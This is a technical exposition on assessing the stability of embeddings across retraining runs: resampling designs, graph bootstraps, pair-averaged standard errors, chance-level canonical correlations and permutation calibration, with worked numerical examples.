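A bootstrap copy of an archive with N articles consists of N articles drawn from it with replacement. Each draw misses a given article with probability 1 − 1/N, so the whole copy misses it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. For large N this is close to 1/e, or 0.368. A copy therefore contains about 63.2% of the original articles. About 37% of the originals appear once, 18% twice and 8% three times or more.

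If the researcher draws two copies separately, each article has a 0.632², or about 40%, chance of being in both. For the news archive, that means about 3,996 articles are in both training sets, 4,651 are in only one and 1,353 are in neither. About 63% of the distinct articles in run 1 are also in run 2.

Researchers also use subsamples, which they draw without replacement. Stability selection, a method that Sankaran applies to learned features, repeatedly draws half of the data and counts how often a regression picks each feature. Two halves drawn this way share a quarter of the archive on average. The researcher can avoid this overlap by splitting the archive into two disjoint halves, but each model has only 5,000 articles to learn from.

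Bootstrap copies of an archive overlap, but they can still differ from each other about as much as new archives do. Average article length is one example. If article length has variance s², the difference between the average lengths in two new archives of N articles has variance 2s²/N. Within one archive, the average of each bootstrap copy varies around the archive's average with variance of about s²/N, so the difference between two copies' averages also has variance of about 2s²/N. The repeated articles make each copy's average noisier by just enough to offset the overlap.

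The average of a subsample of m articles has variance (s²/m)(1 − m/N) around the archive's average. This is again s²/N when m is half of N, but only a ninth of that when m is 90% of N.

The correlation between two runs behaves differently from the difference between them. Suppose that along one direction, each run's embedding is a true signal with variance 1 across items, plus a deviation caused by the training articles. Let σ² be the variance of this deviation when a model trains on 10,000 new articles. Runs on two new archives have unrelated deviations, so their correlation is 1/(1 + σ²). Runs on two bootstrap copies share the deviation of the original archive, and each adds its own. If the model responds to its data as an average does, the shared deviation and each added deviation have variance σ², so the correlation is (1 + σ²)/(1 + 2σ²).

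The table applies this calculation to five designs. The fourth column gives the squared difference between two averages, scaled so that the value for two new archives is 1. The last two columns show the correlation each design would give if two new archives correlated at 0.80 or 0.50.

| Two training sets | Distinct articles in each | Articles in both | Squared difference | If truly 0.80 | If truly 0.50 |
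|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New archives | 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bootstrap copies | 6,321 | 3,996 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random halves | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Disjoint halves | 5,000 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Random 90% subsamples | 9,000 | 8,100 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

So the bootstrap exaggerates agreement in this model, slightly when the embedding is stable and a lot when it is not. Both runs share the archive's chance features, which raise the correlation as if they were signal. The 90% subsamples hardly test the embedding. Von Luxburg calls this trivial stability, and also warns that a large enough change to the data can destroy the structure that the algorithm should find. The review adds that this trade-off is hard to quantify in practice.

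A neural network responds to its data differently from an average, which can lower the score. In a bootstrap run it trains on only 6,321 distinct articles, some of them several times, and may memorise the repeated ones. If it needs close to 10,000 different articles to learn a feature reliably, two bootstrap runs may agree less than two runs on new archives. Without further evidence, nobody can tell which effect is larger for a given model.

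Training two models on disjoint halves of the data, 5,000 articles each, partly checks whether overlap explains their agreement. If the agreement score is high, overlap cannot be the reason. If it is much lower than the bootstrap score, the cause may be either the lack of overlap or the smaller training sets. Training on disjoint sets of 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 articles would show whether agreement is still rising with the amount of data.

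*Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) lists the bootstrap, subsampling and splitting as the standard ways to vary a dataset. Five years earlier, von Luxburg had found no published clustering work that used the bootstrap, but pointed out that it has the advantage of not requiring the researcher to choose a subsample size.

### Separating the data from the seed

*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports that one seed usually controls the data split, the starting weights and the order of augmented images, so a disagreement between runs can't be traced to any one of them. The study adds a second design in which the split stays fixed and the seed controls only the training. Comparing the two designs shows how much of the disagreement depends on which images were in the training set.

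Antoniak and Mimno used three settings to separate the causes of variation. In the fixed setting, every model read the same documents in the same order, so only the algorithm's own randomness could make the results differ. The shuffled setting changed the order of the documents, and the bootstrap setting changed which documents were present. For all four algorithms they tested, including or leaving out specific documents could change word similarities substantially. In some cases, a word's lists of ten nearest neighbours had no members in common across bootstrap copies. Changing only the seed would not have revealed this variation.

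A crossed design gives more detail by training one model for every combination of resample and seed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a statistical model of this kind for agents trained on maps. It divides the variation in their results into parts due to the seed, the map, the interaction between the two, and noise from repeated evaluation. For embeddings, the resample can take the place of the map.

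Suppose the researcher makes five resamples of the news archive and trains four models on each, using the same four seeds every time. The 20 models form 190 pairs. In 30 pairs the models share their data but not their seed, in 40 they share their seed but not their data, and in 120 they share neither. The disagreement between two models is one minus their mean canonical correlation. The figures below are invented.

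| Pairs of runs | Average disagreement | Sources of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new seed | 0.12 | seed, remainder |
| New data, same seed | 0.15 | data, remainder |
| New data, new seed | 0.20 | data, seed, remainder |

Subtracting the first row from the last gives 0.08 for the data, and subtracting the second row gives 0.05 for the seed. The remaining 0.07 includes both the interaction between data and seed and the noise that the seed does not control, such as the order in which graphics processors add numbers. Repeating a few runs with the same data and seed would measure that noise on its own. The subtraction is approximate because CCA finds a new alignment for every pair.

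Varying only the seed would give a disagreement of 0.12 here and miss two fifths of the total. Varying only the data would give 0.15, which is too low if people who retrain the model will also use new seeds. Sharing a seed across resamples keeps the starting weights the same, but it doesn't fully control the training order, because the same positions hold different articles in each resample.

In *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, Shimizu (2026) considers economists who download a finished embedding model and cannot change its training data because they never see it. Shimizu recommends reporting how much the economic estimates change across embeddings trained for the same task with different seeds. This check is useful, but it cannot show how the estimates would change with different training data.

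Running more seeds does not provide more data either. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) evaluates models of smell with five seeds on each of five fixed data splits, and warns against treating the 25 results as independent datasets.

### Keeping the comparison set apart

Sankaran splits the data, resamples only the part used to learn features, and evaluates the features on the rest. Using the same items for learning and evaluation would make the features look more important than they are.

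Agreement has a similar problem. If the researcher compared the two runs on the original 10,000 articles, about 40% of them would have been in both training sets. Both models could have fitted peculiarities of those articles, such as an unusual name, and would then agree for reasons that do not carry over to new articles. Another 47% would have been in only one training set, and fitting their peculiarities could make the runs disagree. The score would mix these effects in proportions that depend on the resampling design. The 2,000 further articles in the comparison set avoid this, as long as they are not near-copies of training articles.

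The 1,353 articles in neither copy could also serve as a comparison set, without holding back any data. But each pair of runs would have a different comparison set, so differences between scores would partly reflect differences between articles. With five copies, only about 67 articles would be missing from all of them, which is fewer than the embedding's 100 coordinates.

A single fixed comparison set also has a drawback, because its peculiarities affect every score in the same direction. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) measured a similar effect for prediction error in simulated data. It compared 20 fits on reshuffled training and test sets with 20 fits that used one fixed split and differed only in the algorithm's random state. Reshuffling reduced the standard deviation of the average score by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0, partly because it averaged out errors due to the choice of test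 items. An embedding study can get some of this benefit by repeating the whole procedure with a new comparison set.

Some embedding methods cannot process new items. A basic word embedding, for example, has vectors only for words in its training text, so the comparison set can include only words that both copies contain.

### Making copies of a graph

A graph, or network of nodes joined by edges, is harder to resample than a collection of articles. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations between them. Leaving out a paper also removes every citation to or from it, which changes what a model learns about the remaining papers.

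Jeong and Donnat start from a statistical model of how the graph arose. Each node i has a hidden position U_i between 0 and 1. Nodes i and j are joined with probability W(U_i, U_j), which depends only on their positions, and each node's features are a function of its position plus noise. Nodes with nearly equal positions are therefore almost interchangeable, so the features and edges of one can be substituted for those of another.

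The procedure has three steps.

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of every node. The hidden positions are unknown, so the method estimates closeness from the graph, for example by the number of steps between two nodes.
2. Give each node the features of a node drawn at random from itself and its k neighbours. Copying the whole feature vector preserves the relationships between features.
3. Redraw the edges. In theory, the probability of an edge between i and j is the share of i's k neighbours that have an edge to j. In practice, the algorithm cuts every edge into two ends, picks an end at random and joins it to another free end from a node linked to one of the first node's near neighbours.

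These steps keep the same nodes and simulate how their features and edges could have turned out differently. That suits a citation network if the aim is to describe these particular papers. If the aim is to describe tissue in general, the procedure should also simulate sampling new cells, so Jeong and Donnat first draw the nodes with replacement. The two versions correspond to different populations, so their scores are not interchangeable.

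Jeong and Donnat prove that the edge probabilities become accurate as the graph grows, if W is smooth. Their proof requires the number of neighbours, k, to grow while becoming a vanishing share of all nodes. It also assumes that the neighbours are known. One version of the method approximates this condition by finding neighbours from the graph when it resamples features, and from the features when it resamples edges. The version used for their main results finds neighbours from the graph in both cases. It lacks the theoretical guarantee but kept far more of Cora's structure, with 471 triangles (sets of three nodes all joined to each other) per copy compared with 134.

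Jeong and Donnat made 500 copies of each dataset with k = 20 and compared them with the original. The table also includes results for k = 3 and for deleting 20% of the nodes. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other.

| Cora | Original | Graph bootstrap, k = 20 | Graph bootstrap, k = 3 | Nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 5,278 | 5,172 | 4,794 | 3,383 |
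| Triangles | 1,630 | 471 | 716 | 835 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Nodes in the largest connected part | 2,485 | 2,620 | 2,480 | 1,820 |

With k = 20, the copies keep 98% of the edges but only 29% of the triangles, so they have about the right number of citations but lose most of the tight groups of papers that cite one another. Smaller values of k preserve more triangles but fewer edges, and none of the seven values that Jeong and Donnat tried came close to the original number of triangles.

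This is partly because the method's model draws each edge independently once the positions are fixed, so a triangle appears only when all three of its edges happen to be drawn. In a real citation network, a paper that cites another often also cites some of that paper's references, which forms triangles. On an artificial graph that followed the model exactly, the copies averaged 5 triangles, compared with 7 in the original. Jeong and Donnat acknowledge that the independence assumption has limits on Cora.

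They also write that their copies match the original triangle counts more closely than other methods' copies do. Their results support this for a network of Twitch users but not for Cora, where deleting nodes left 835 triangles and deleting edges left 1,441. The edge-deletion copies still had 96% of their edges, although the stated deletion rate was 20%. At 20%, each triangle would stay intact with probability 0.8³, leaving about 835 triangles, which is still more than the 471 in their own method's copies.

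These losses affect what the stability score means. Every copy lacks most of the triangles, so two models trained on copies can agree very well on a graph that is much less clustered than the real one. Comparing the copies with each other would never reveal that difference. The features also change a lot, since with k = 20 a node keeps its own features only once in 21 draws. If near neighbours in the graph have quite different features, a low score may reflect the resampling more than the model.

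Each score uses three copies, two for training and a third that both models embed. The third copy serves as the comparison set, but it is not new data, since it comes from the same original graph and reuses the same features. With 20 groups of three, each training setting requires 60 copies and 40 trained models. Just one of Jeong and Donnat's methods has 112 listed settings, so searching all of them would take 4,480 training runs.

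### Can one trained model stand in for many?

One way to reduce that computation is to train a single model and simulate the rest of the variation. Sankaran tested this in 2022 by comparing three ways of drawing a confidence region around each item. Each region should have a 95% chance of containing the item's true position in a low-dimensional summary of the embedding.

The nonparametric bootstrap trains a separate feature learner on each of B resamples. It applies every learner to the held-out items, reduces each embedding to a few dimensions, and uses Procrustes alignment to put the results in common coordinates. Each item then has B positions, whose mean and covariance define an ellipse.

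The parametric bootstrap trains only one learner. It fits a model in which the features are a few underlying coordinates plus noise, then creates artificial embeddings by adding resampled noise to the fitted coordinates and shuffling the columns. The compromise trains a smaller number of learners and creates more embeddings from each in the same way.

Sankaran first tried all three methods on data with 1,000 items, 100 variables and two underlying dimensions. The nominal 95% regions contained the true position 95.2% of the time with the nonparametric bootstrap, 96.4% with the parametric bootstrap and 99.9% with the compromise, which trained 100 learners. So one learner appeared to be enough, and the compromise's regions were too large.

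But this test favored the shortcut. Sankaran's "learner" was a standard matrix decomposition with some added noise and shuffled columns, not a trained neural network, and the parametric bootstrap assumes nearly the same process.

The second simulation used 10,000 artificial images of cells and three real feature learners: a network trained to predict a property of each image, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the images, and a simpler method based on random image patches. This time the parametric regions were smaller than the nonparametric ones for every type of learner. Sankaran could not calculate coverage because the learned features had no known true positions. But the nonparametric regions come from models that were actually retrained, and the single-learner method did not reproduce the differences between those models. Sankaran concludes that the single-learner method underestimates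 uncertainty in such settings.

The compromise was again the most conservative method in this simulation. On the breast cancer images, its regions were intermediate in size for two of the learners and much larger for the autoencoder, perhaps because the alignment failed. Sankaran has no explanation for the large regions in the simulations. They may arise because the method counts some noise twice, once in the differences between learners and again in the resampled noise it adds.

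For a stability score, the researcher should therefore retrain the whole model on every resample. The ellipses also show differences in uncertainty between items, which a single score averaged over all items would hide. In the breast cancer data, for example, patches with many immune cells tended to have more uncertain positions than others.

### Averaging over pairs that share a model

B trained models form B(B − 1)/2 pairs, so ten models give 45 scores. Their mean is a natural summary, but two mistakes are easy to make.

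Including pairs that match a model with itself biases the average. The usual formula for instability, as von Luxburg gives it, averages the distance over all B² pairs of B models. The B self-pairs each have a distance of zero, so the result is too small by a factor of (B − 1)/B. With a similarity score, the self-pairs equal 1 and the average is too high. For example, with five models and a true average of 0.80, the formula would give 0.84.

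The other mistake is to treat the 45 scores as 45 independent measurements. Each model appears in nine of them, so one unusual model affects all nine. Let v be the variance of a single score and c the covariance between two scores that share a model. The variance of the mean over all pairs is then

(2 / (B(B − 1))) · (v + 2(B − 2)c)

Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, and two scores that share a model have a correlation of 0.4. Treating the 45 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.04/√45, or 0.006. The formula gives 0.016, nearly three times as large.

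Jeong and Donnat avoid the problem by using each model in only one pair. The scores are then independent given the original graph, and the ordinary standard error applies. Ten models would give five such pairs and a standard error of 0.018, so using all 45 pairs improves the precision only a little.

When every pair is in use, the jackknife provides a simple interval. It recalculates the overall mean with each model left out in turn and measures how much the result moves. This amounts to averaging each model's scores with all the others, taking the standard deviation s of these B averages, and computing

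standard error = 2(B − 1)s / ((B − 2)√B)

With ten models and s = 0.023, the standard error is 0.016. For a mean of 0.80, an approximate 95% interval based on the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom runs from 0.76 to 0.84. A researcher who bootstraps the models instead has to discard any pair that contains the same model twice, because its perfect score would inflate the average.

A crossed design needs an interval that accounts for variation between both resamples and seeds. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* draws participants and seeds with replacement in every bootstrap repetition. A common shortcut is to average over the seeds first, which leaves out the variation between them and made the study's intervals about a fifth narrower. In one comparison, the shortcut gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which suggests a small positive effect. When the seeds were also drawn, the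 interval widened to run from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the study reported no effect.

Using very few resamples also limits what a comparison can establish. If one training method beats another on all five resamples, a two-sided sign test still gives a p-value of 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. A test that uses the size of the differences may give a smaller p-value, but it requires more assumptions about how the differences are distributed.

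All these intervals describe uncertainty due to the limited number of resamples, and they shrink as the researcher trains more models. They do not cover the uncertainty from having this archive instead of another. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) makes the same distinction for prediction error: the resampling design determines only which items enter which training set, and the variation between datasets remains when those choices are fixed. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 bootstrap copies would give a precise estimate of the correlation at 0.83, while two new archives would give 0.80. To estimate how much the score varies between archives, the researcher would have to repeat the study on several separate collections or on disjoint parts of a large one.

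## Agreement by chance: embedding width and sample size

The second premise is that the score exceeds what chance alone would produce. Suppose the researcher replaced run 2's embedding of the 2,000 comparison articles with random numbers unrelated to run 1. CCA would still give a largest correlation of a little over 0.4 and a mean correlation of about 0.19. If both embeddings had 512 coordinates instead of 100, the largest correlation would be about 0.87.

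### Two planes that have to meet

Each column of an embedding is a list of n numbers, or a vector in n-dimensional space. Centring makes every column sum to zero, which leaves n − 1 dimensions. The weighted sums of p columns form a p-dimensional subspace, such as a line for p = 1 or a plane for p = 2. The correlation between two centred columns is the cosine of the angle between them, so the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two embeddings' subspaces.

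In the toy example with four articles and a width of two, each embedding's columns span a plane through the origin of a three-dimensional space. Two such planes always share at least a line. A column along that line can be written as a weighted sum of either embedding's columns, so the first canonical correlation would have been 1 even if run 2 had consisted of random numbers.

When p + q exceeds n − 1, subspaces of dimensions p and q share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, point out that this forces at least that many canonical correlations to equal 1 (they work with uncentred data, so n replaces n − 1). If the researcher compared two 100-dimensional embeddings on 150 articles, at least 51 of the 100 correlations would equal 1.

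If one embedding of n samples has n − 1 linearly independent columns after centering, those columns span the whole space of centered vectors of length n. Every canonical correlation is then 1, whatever the other embedding contains.

Kornblith and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Suppose two embeddings of n items both have rank n, meaning that each has n independent columns. Any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must give both the same score against any third embedding. This is because the columns of a rank-n embedding can produce every possible list of n numbers, so a linear map can turn one such embedding into the other. Such a measure therefore cannot tell embeddings apart once they are at least as wide as the number of items. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional network layers have more units than the training set has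 images. For those layers, a researcher would need more images to compare two networks this way than to train them.

Embeddings can agree by chance even when the score is low. In simulations with unrelated embeddings, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that the mean canonical correlation peaked when the width was close to the sample size n and fell for wider embeddings. The mean would fall this way if the software divided the sum of n − 1 perfect correlations by a width larger than n − 1.

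### The chance level

For unrelated embeddings with p ≤ q, the mean squared canonical correlation is on average

q / (n − 1)

A random direction in n − 1 dimensions has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along each of n − 1 perpendicular axes. A subspace spanned by q of those axes therefore captures, on average, q/(n − 1) of the squared length. The mean squared canonical correlation is this captured share, averaged over the p whitened directions of the narrower embedding.

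This result does not require normally distributed data. If we average over every possible reordering of one embedding's rows, the mean squared correlation is exactly q/(n − 1), where q is the width of the wider embedding and n is the number of items, as long as neither embedding has redundant columns. With 2,000 items, two unrelated embeddings of width 50 have a chance level of 0.025. Widening one of them to 200 raises the level to 0.10.

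The largest correlation is much higher than the average because CCA searches for it. In 1980 Wachter described how the squared correlations spread out when p, q and n are all large. For p = q and a = p/n, the largest squared correlation approaches

4a(1 − a)

Bykhovskaya and Gorin illustrate the spread by simulating 500 observations of two independent normal datasets, 100 and 150 variables wide, so all the true correlations were zero. Wachter's formula for unequal widths predicts squared sample correlations from about 0.01 to 0.75, and the simulated values followed the predicted distribution.

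The table gives chance levels for several sizes. The last two columns contain ordinary correlations, not squared ones. The mean correlation comes from Wachter's distribution and is close to 0.85√a in every row.

| Width of each embedding | Items | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 914 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
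| 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The largest correlation varies little around its limit. For width 100 and 1,000 items, the theory that Bykhovskaya and Gorin review gives an average of about 0.59 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. At width eight, the limit is a rough guide, and the largest correlation is typically slightly below it.

For normal data, these levels depend only on p, q and n. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that the covariances within each embedding do not affect them, so a low-variance direction contributes as much chance agreement as a high-variance one. The results also hold for many other distributions. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved that the largest correlation follows the same distribution if extreme values are rare enough, though the proof still assumes independent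 items.

Chance levels matter most when researchers compare models of different widths. Jeong and Donnat's raw distance favors narrow models, while the mean correlation favors wide ones. With 2,000 articles, the mean correlation expected by chance is 0.19 for an embedding of width 100 and 0.13 for one of width 50. The tuning procedure Jeong and Donnat describe does not correct for this. If all the candidates have the same width and none has collapsed, they share the same chance level, so it should not affect their ranking much.

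### How chance distorts real agreement

Bykhovskaya and Gorin also consider two datasets that share one signal with true correlation ρ and are otherwise unrelated. For equal widths, the signal affects the largest sample correlation only if ρ² is greater than a/(1 − a). Below that threshold, the largest correlation approaches the same limit as it would with no shared signal. Above it, the largest sample correlation approaches

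(1 − a)ρ + a/ρ

which is always higher than ρ unless ρ is 1.

| True correlation of the shared signal | Width 100, 2,000 items | Width 100, 1,000 items | Width 512, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

With 512 coordinates and 2,000 items, the largest correlation is about the same whether the embeddings share a signal of 0.5 or no signal. The error is small for strong signals but grows as the signal weakens, so chance makes unstable embeddings look more stable than they are and reduces the measured differences between models.

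A researcher who observes a correlation clearly above the chance limit can solve the formula for ρ. For example, an observed 0.65 in the middle column corresponds to a true correlation of 0.5. But the formula applies only when the embeddings share one signal among many unrelated directions. Retrained embeddings usually share many signals, so the formula cannot correct a whole list of correlations.

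The canonical variables are also inaccurate when there are few items. In Bykhovskaya and Gorin's model, the estimated direction of the shared signal stays at a fixed angle to the true one as the embedding widths and the number of items grow together. Interpreting the shared directions, for example as sport versus politics, requires more items than finding out whether the embeddings agree.

### How many items CCA needs

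Brain researchers have the most practical experience with this problem because they often relate many brain measurements to many behavioural ones in a few hundred people. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated the method of a well-known study and obtained canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between brain connectivity and symptoms. Neither was statistically significant in a permutation test, and both fell to about zero in people left out of the fit. The original analysis had about 1.3 people per variable. Its connectivity measures had also been chosen from roughly 30,000 candidates for their correlation with symptoms in the same people, which raised the canonical correlations further.

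Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated pairs of datasets with one known association to find how many observations CCA needs. When the true correlation was 0.3, CCA needed about 50 observations per variable, counting the variables in both datasets, to detect the association 90% of the time and estimate its strength, its weights and two related quantities with less than 10% error. Stronger associations required fewer observations.

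In a collection of 100 published analyses from 31 brain studies, most had fewer than ten observations per variable. This ratio alone predicted the reported correlation with an R² of 0.83. Because the studies used different measurements and different groups of people, this suggests that sample size strongly influenced the results.

Real data showed the same pattern. Helmer and colleagues reduced brain and behavioural data to 100 components each and repeatedly analysed subsamples. In a dataset of about 1,000 people, the correlation kept falling as the subsamples grew. In a dataset of 20,000, it settled near 0.5, and the weights became almost identical between separate subsamples. The smaller dataset also gave a significant result, so significance did not guarantee reliable weights.

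*Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, a review, lists recommended minimums of 10, 42 and 50 participants per variable for canonical correlation analysis, and notes that most of the studies it covers fall short of even the lowest. Two embeddings of width 100 have 200 variables in total, so these rules would require 2,000, 8,400 and 10,000 items. For width 512, the range is about 10,000 to 51,000.

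The strictest rule may require more data than a stability study needs. It assumes a true correlation of 0.3 and requires accurate weights, while two runs of a good embedding model may have many correlations above 0.8. But Helmer and colleagues studied only the strongest association, and a mean correlation also includes the weakest ones, which they expect to need more data.

Using more items is the simplest remedy and often takes little compute, because embedding another article does not require retraining. The mean squared correlation expected by chance falls in proportion to 1/n, but the mean correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√n. Reducing the mean correlation to 0.05 would take about 29,000 items for width 100 and 148,000 for width 512. Sometimes there are no more items, as with the papers in Cora or the words in a word embedding's vocabulary.

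### Narrower embeddings, ridge penalties and held-out items

Researchers who cannot add items can reduce the embeddings' width first, as SVCCA does. Reducing both embeddings from 512 to 50 components would lower the mean squared correlation expected by chance from 0.26 to 0.025 with 2,000 items. Researchers have to choose the components from each embedding separately, because choosing them for their match with the other embedding raises chance agreement again, as it did in the depression study.

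However, the discarded components may contain real agreement. Helmer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which keeping fewer components reduces the number of items needed, but may also weaken the remaining correlation, which increases that number. In the dataset of 20,000 people, the estimated correlation rose as they kept more components, then levelled off at about 10 behavioural and 20 to 40 brain components. They advise against a fixed number such as 100. For the smaller dataset, a selection method chose 68 brain and 32 behavioural components, which gave higher correlations in held-out people and more stable weights.

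Ridge-regularised CCA, which probably goes back to a 1976 paper by Hrishikesh Vinod, keeps every direction but limits the influence of those with low variance. It adds a positive constant λ to the variances before whitening, so Σ_X becomes Σ_X + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Σ_X + λI always has an inverse, even when the embedding is wider than the number of items. If a matched pair of directions has variances v and w, the penalty multiplies its correlation by √(v/(v + λ)) · √(w/(w + λ)).

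In runs C and D above, the two shared signals had variance 1 and the six noise directions had variance 0.0001. With λ = 0.01, the penalty multiplies the correlation of a signal by 0.99 and that of a noise direction by 0.01. This nearly eliminates chance correlations among the noise directions, but the mean is still taken over all eight directions, so it stays at about 0.25. We still have to decide whether low-variance directions should count in the average.

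The penalty also means that two identical embeddings score less than 1, and that multiplying one embedding by ten changes the score. As λ grows, the method favours directions with high covariance over those with high correlation, as partial least squares does. Helmer and colleagues found that with few observations, the weights from partial least squares were fairly stable across samples but far from the truth, and were drawn towards the direction of highest variance in each dataset. A heavy penalty could therefore make the shared directions look reproducible when they mainly reflect the direction of highest variance in each embedding.

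Held-out CCA deals with chance agreement more directly. The researcher splits the comparison set in half, finds the canonical weights on one half, applies them to the other and measures the correlations there. If the embeddings are unrelated, each correlation has an expected value of zero and, with 1,000 articles in the second half, a standard deviation of about 0.03. The researcher has to keep the signs, because averaging absolute values would give a positive result even for unrelated embeddings.

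The held-out correlation is too low when the embeddings really agree, because the weights fitted on the first half contain errors. Helmer and colleagues found that held-out correlations underestimated the true correlation by about as much as ordinary CCA overestimated it, so reporting both gives an approximate range for the true correlation. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* reports the same contrast in health data from a large British study. As the sample grew, the correlations fell among the people used for fitting and rose among the held-out people. The held-out correlations exceeded those from shuffled data only with at least 487 people.

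Splitting the articles in half also makes weak agreement harder to detect. For embeddings of width 100 and 2,000 articles, a single shared signal needs a true correlation above 0.23 to stand out from chance. With 1,000 articles for fitting, the threshold rises to 0.33. Repeating the procedure with the halves swapped reduces random variation but does not lower this threshold.

### Shuffling one embedding

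Permutation calibration estimates the chance level from the embeddings themselves. The researcher shuffles the rows of one embedding, so each article's vector from run 1 is paired with a random article's vector from run 2. Shuffling preserves both embeddings' widths, variances and unusual values but removes any connection between matching articles. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses this shuffling to compute a calibrated score in five steps.

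1. Compute the observed score s from the correctly matched rows.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, with a new shuffle each time.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s. The threshold τ is the score in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. For K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 scores in ascending order.
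4. Compute the p-value as one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as large as s, divided by K + 1.
5. Compute the calibrated score as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

The calibrated score is 0 when the agreement is no better than the threshold and 1 when it is perfect. If the two news runs have a mean correlation of 0.80 and the threshold is 0.19, the calibrated score is 0.75. For embeddings of width 512, the threshold would be about 0.44, and the same mean correlation would give a calibrated score of 0.64.

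The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles, after finding that the thresholds settled by about 50 and the calibrated scores by 100 to 200. In simulations with embedding widths from 128 to 2,048 and sample sizes from 128 to 4,096 items, calibration removed the chance agreement for every measure tested, including CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA. It also worked for data with many extreme values. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, and the detection rate rose quickly as the real agreement got stronger.

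CCA is slow to calibrate because every shuffle needs a new singular value decomposition. Shuffling doesn't change the embeddings' covariances, so the researcher can whiten both embeddings once, but still has to recompute the cross-covariance and its singular values for each shuffle. When comparing real networks, the study's authors calibrated the CCA-based measures on only 12 language models and 4 vision models, while the faster measures covered all 204 pairs.

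That comparison tested a claim that image and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Each pair of models embedded 1,024 images and their captions. Before calibration, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking. Calibration reduced this to 0.45 and removed SVCCA's apparent trend, but hardly changed measures based on nearest neighbours. All 204 pairs still showed significant agreement. Calibration therefore removed most of the evidence that overall geometry becomes more similar with capability, but the evidence from nearest neighbours remained strong.

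Part of the original trend arose because earlier work compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. A deeper model gives more chances of a high score. The correction is to apply each shuffle to all the layers and take the highest score again. A researcher who reports the most stable of several layers should do the same, because calibrating each layer separately and then picking the best would leave some of the inflation.

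The p-value is a poor measure of the size of the agreement. With 2,000 articles, even a modest shared signal can make a score significant, and with 200 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 1/201 (about 0.005), however strong the agreement is. The calibrated score is more informative, but it does not estimate the true mean correlation.

Suppose two embeddings of width 512 share exactly 256 directions and are otherwise unrelated, so the true mean canonical correlation is 0.5. With 2,000 items, the other 256 correlations average about 0.33 by chance, which raises the raw score to 0.67. The threshold from shuffled data is about 0.44, so the calibrated score is 0.40. Calibration subtracts too much because shuffling makes all 512 directions unrelated, while only 256 are unrelated in the real comparison.

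Subtracting the average shuffled score instead of the threshold, then dividing by one minus that average, worked about as well in the paper's tests. For the mean squared correlation, this gives the same formula as adjusted R² in ordinary regression, and no shuffling is needed because the average is exactly q/(n − 1). Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores was less reliable because those scores can be skewed.

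### Models that see the same items

Shuffling tests only whether the two embeddings are related at all. Embeddings from two models that process the same articles are nearly always related, even if neither model has learned anything.

Suppose each article enters the model as 300 uncorrelated word frequencies with equal variance, and an untrained network multiplies them by a random matrix to produce 100 coordinates. Two such networks with different random matrices give two 100-dimensional subspaces of the same 300-dimensional space. Their mean squared canonical correlation is about 100/300, or 0.33, and their mean correlation is about 0.51. Shuffling would give chance levels of 0.05 and 0.19, so a permutation test would show strong agreement between two untrained networks. More articles would not remove this agreement, because it is real and comes from the shared input. If the networks had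 300 or more coordinates, every correlation would be 1.

CCA ignores invertible linear maps, so it treats two wide random linear networks as identical. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, some of them linear, and the calibrated CKA score stayed at zero. That result does not carry over to CCA, because CKA does not ignore invertible linear maps.

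Two untrained networks with different starting weights provide a stricter baseline. The researcher embeds the comparison set with each network and computes the same stability score. Morcos and colleagues' experiments suggest that this baseline can be high, with PWCCA scores of about 0.33 to 0.37 for untrained networks, compared with 0.53 to 0.72 after training. If the two news runs scored 0.80 and two untrained networks scored 0.55, training would account for much less of the agreement than a comparison with the shuffled level of 0.19 suggests.

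The untrained baseline is informative only if the runs start from different weights. If every resample uses the same seed, the untrained networks are identical and score 1. Training can then only lower the score, and some of the final agreement may remain from the shared starting weights.

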